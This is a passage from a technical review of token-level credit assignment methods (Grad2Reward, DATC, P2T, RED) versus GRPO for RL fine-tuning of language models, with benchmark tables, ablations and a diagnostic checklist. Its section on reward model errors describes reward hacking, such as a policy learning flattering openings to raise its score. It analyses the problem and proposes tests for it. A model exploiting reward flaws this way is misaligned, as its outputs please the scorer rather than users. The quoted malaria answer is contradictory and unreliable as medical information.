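| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 49.4 | 38.7 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 51.1 | 39.6 | 42.0 |

Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all 24 combinations of model, question set and grader. The average gain was 2.8 points with the Qwen grader and 2.3 with the Mistral grader. Since the gains appear with both graders, the policy probably did not just learn the preferences of one. However, the rubrics come from the same datasets in training and testing, so both graders score answers for the same kinds of content.

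A test that does not use the rubrics is inconclusive. After training on science questions, the policy scored 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with 24.7% for GRPO. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a 30-billion-parameter one raised the HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength, because training then doesn't need a large judge. But the small difference is a little surprising if the gain from token rewards depends on accurate attribution, since a larger judge should recognise good medical advice more reliably. Part of that gain could come from using future returns, which gives early tokens larger advantages whatever their attribution scores. Shuffling the softmax shares would test this, but they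 report no shuffled or random run, and no repeated seeds.

### DATC on general preferences

Hu and colleagues trained on 2,000 general instructions for 250 updates, with eight responses to each instruction. The "Base" policies had only brief training on example answers beforehand, while the "Instruct" policies were finished chat models. The table shows the win rates, again judged by GPT-4.1, and, for DATC, the standard deviation over three seeds.

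| Starting policy | AlpacaEval: GRPO | AlpacaEval: DATC | Arena-Hard: GRPO | Arena-Hard: DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B Base | 37.4% | 49.6 ± 1.1% | 28.5% | 39.3 ± 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 72.8% | 73.7 ± 1.6% | 73.6% | 74.9 ± 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Base | 9.7% | 12.6 ± 0.9% | 2.8% | 5.1 ± 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 21.6% | 27.1 ± 1.3% | 8.4% | 9.4 ± 0.6% |

DATC is ahead in every comparison, but the gains on Qwen3-14B Instruct are smaller than DATC's standard deviation. The gain on Qwen3-14B Base is far too large for variation between DATC's seeds to explain. Longer answers don't explain it either, because DATC's responses were shorter than GRPO's at the end of training for both Base policies.

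All runs stopped after 250 updates, so DATC may have learned faster without being able to reach a higher final score. Singh and colleagues saw this with their choice of prompts, whose lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training ran twice as long. GRPO and DATC also used the same learning rate, which was not tuned separately for GRPO.

Hu and colleagues then compared several kinds of credit on Qwen3-14B Base, starting each run from the same policy. The reward column shows the training reward model's average score on new prompts.

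| Credit | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (1–10) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATC | 49.57% | 39.31% | 7.99 | 13.35 |
| Uniform (GRPO) | 37.39% | 28.49% | 7.70 | 10.87 |
| P2T | 36.40% | 29.68% | 7.66 | 10.96 |
| DATC, shuffled weights | 32.62% | 26.99% | 7.51 | 10.73 |
| RED | 13.21% | 22.30% | 6.93 | 6.14 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.00% | 3.15% | 6.53 | 3.75 |
| DATC without the directional term | 1.53% | 1.23% | 2.71 | −4.02 |

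Human readers agreed with the automatic judges. Seven evaluators chose the best of four responses to each of 120 new prompts, without knowing which method produced each response. The prompts were divided equally among three training seeds. DATC won 78 prompts, GRPO 20, P2T 18 and RED 4. This is the strongest evidence in the comparison, because the evaluators don't share the reward model's training.

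The 17-point gap on AlpacaEval between DATC and its shuffled copy shows that it matters which token gets which weight. But shuffling removes both the information from the reward model's gradient and DATC's tendency to concentrate updates where the policy had a real choice, and either could help. DATC has this tendency, much as entropy weights do, because its credit is close to zero wherever the policy was nearly certain of its token. Suppose such tokens have a standardised credit of 0, while two tokens at real choices have credits of +1.5 and −1.5. With an advantage of 1 and a temperature of 1, the exponentials in the softmax are 1 for the near-certain tokens and 4.5 and 0.2 for the other two, which average 2.35. Shuffling weights only among tokens with similar probabilities under the policy could isolate what the gradient adds.

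Hu and colleagues checked single updates and found that DATC did better in all 100 batches, but that check can't replace such a training run. Singh and colleagues found that a gradient test ranked their methods correctly by cost but overestimated final accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points.

### Why P2T gained on mathematics but not here

P2T's results are almost the same as GRPO's on every measure in the comparison. One likely reason is that a general reward model scores only the whole response, so P2T could not benefit from step scores. On mathematics, step scores alone accounted for 2.6 points of P2T's 5.8-point gain.

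The conversion may have removed the rest. The appendix to DATC lists the settings that all methods shared, but it gives no redistribution strength, padding token or tuning for P2T. It also doesn't explain how a method for steps treats a response with a single score. Suppose the whole response counted as one step, P2T's default strength of 0.5 applied, and the bonus multiplied the response's advantage:

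| Length of the step | Extra weight of an average token | Extra weight of a token with ten times the average share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1% | 10% |
| 500 tokens | 0.1% | 1% |

With weights this close to uniform, P2T would train almost the same policy as GRPO, however good or bad its attribution scores were. The near-tie in the results is consistent with this. The softmax from the conference version could behave quite differently, since it can give one token nearly the whole bonus.

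The domain may matter too. A wrong number in a calculation can make a whole step wrong, so it makes sense for a process reward model's score to depend on that number. Helpfulness and tone depend on many words together, and replacing one of them with padding may mostly show how the reward model scores damaged text. The failure of span masking on programming problems also suggests that the domain matters, although its pattern matching is a simpler explanation.

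A fair test would convert P2T's attribution scores using DATC's method, with weights between 0.25 and 4 and a mean of 1. The two runs would then differ only in the scores. If DATC still led by 13 points, the lead would be due to its comparison with the policy's alternatives. If most of the gap closed, the conversion would explain most of DATC's original lead.

RED's poor result is similarly hard to interpret. Li and colleagues designed it for PPO, where a critic corrects for errors in the prefix scores. With GRPO, one can use each difference between prefix scores directly or add up the future differences, and the two give different updates. Hu and colleagues don't report which they used, or whether they tuned the size of the rewards. The comparison is good evidence that DATC works better than GRPO, but much weaker evidence about how well P2T or RED could work at their best.

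### When the reward model is wrong

Accurate attribution passes on a reward model's mistakes and can make the policy learn them faster. Suppose again that an opening compliment raises the score of a response, and that the response has an advantage of +1. Under GRPO, the compliment gets +1 like every other token, but an attribution weight of 4 raises this to +4, so the policy learns it faster. The attribution scores can also help developers discover the problem, because the compliment ranks at the top.

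Learning to exploit such flaws is called reward hacking. None of the studies of P2T, Grad2Reward, DATC or span masking was designed to measure it. Hu and colleagues' DATC results allow an indirect check because they include both the training reward and win rates from another judge. If DATC mainly led to reward hacking, the reward should rise while the win rate stays flat or falls.

| Starting policy | GRPO's gain from training: reward | AlpacaEval (points) | DATC's further gain: reward | AlpacaEval (points) |
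|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B Base | 7.12 | 30.4 | 2.48 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 2.32 | 9.5 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Base | 12.63 | 5.7 | 7.25 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 19.87 | 10.1 | 5.12 | 5.5 |

There is no clear sign that DATC exploits its reward model more than GRPO does. For Llama-3.1-8B Base, DATC's large increase in reward came with only a 2.9-point increase in win rate, but the gain per unit of reward was nearly as low for GRPO (0.45 points, compared with 0.39 for DATC). DATC's rate is clearly lower than GRPO's only for Qwen3-14B Instruct, where the gains are too small to interpret. The automatic judge could still share some of the reward model's preferences, and the human evaluation covered only Qwen3-14B Base.

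An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how a rubric can miss factual problems. A user asks which malaria medicine to take without knowing the destination. The policy trained with Grad2Reward first answers that chloroquine doesn't work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, then that it works against most strains. Zhang and colleagues cite this answer for its "high factual fidelity". The GRPO answer makes the same sweeping claim about chloroquine, so the example doesn't show that token rewards caused the error.

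Token rewards can harm training when they are weighted too heavily, even if they point in the right direction. When Singh and colleagues gave their process reward five times its largest harmless weight, final accuracy was 12.4 points below GRPO's. The reward still agreed closely with an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy, but the policy became much more random and moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as in the low-weight runs. They consider this consistent with over-optimization.

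Developers could test for reward hacking directly by training a copy of the reward model to favour a harmless phrase, a known flaw, and then counting how often policies trained with uniform, shuffled and real weights use the phrase. Comparing the policies at the same distance from their starting point would help show whether a policy learned the flaw faster in particular or simply learned faster in general.

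### A checklist

When a run gives poor results, it helps to inspect the weights before changing the attribution method. Several of these problems can be found by checking only a few responses.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Real weights do no better than shuffled ones | Scores attached to the wrong positions; a poor attribution baseline; large errors in the gradient estimate | Print each token beside its weight; compare a sample of gradient scores with exact occlusion |
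| Results are almost the same as with GRPO | Shares too small in long responses; a softmax close to uniform | Compare the largest weights with the median; log the evenness of the weights |
| Results fall below GRPO within a few updates | A sign error; bad steps with positive rewards; penalties on the wrong tokens | Calculate the advantages by hand for one good and one bad response |
| The policy's choices suddenly become much more random | Updates too large; too much weight on token rewards | Log the mean weight; narrow the range; halve the weight of the token rewards |
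| Words break apart or grammar deteriorates | Strong suppression of tokens that the policy was nearly certain about | Set the weights of those tokens to 1 and repeat the run |
| Responses keep getting longer or shorter | An attribution baseline whose score depends on length; future returns | Score baselines of several lengths; repeat without future returns |
| The same positions score highest in every response | Attention to the first tokens; formatting; end-of-response tokens | Average the scores by position and token type |
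| The training reward rises but outside evaluations don't | Reward hacking | Read the highest-weighted tokens in the highest-scoring responses; score them with a second reward model |
| The gain disappears when GRPO gets a new learning rate | Token rewards compensated for slow learning | Tune the learning rate for both methods with the same number of trials |
| The gain appears in only one seed or at one checkpoint | Chance | Fix the final checkpoint in advance and add paired seeds |
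| A method works on mathematics but not on another task | An unreliable scorer; no step scores; spans that don't suit the task | Test the scorer on labelled examples from the new task before training |
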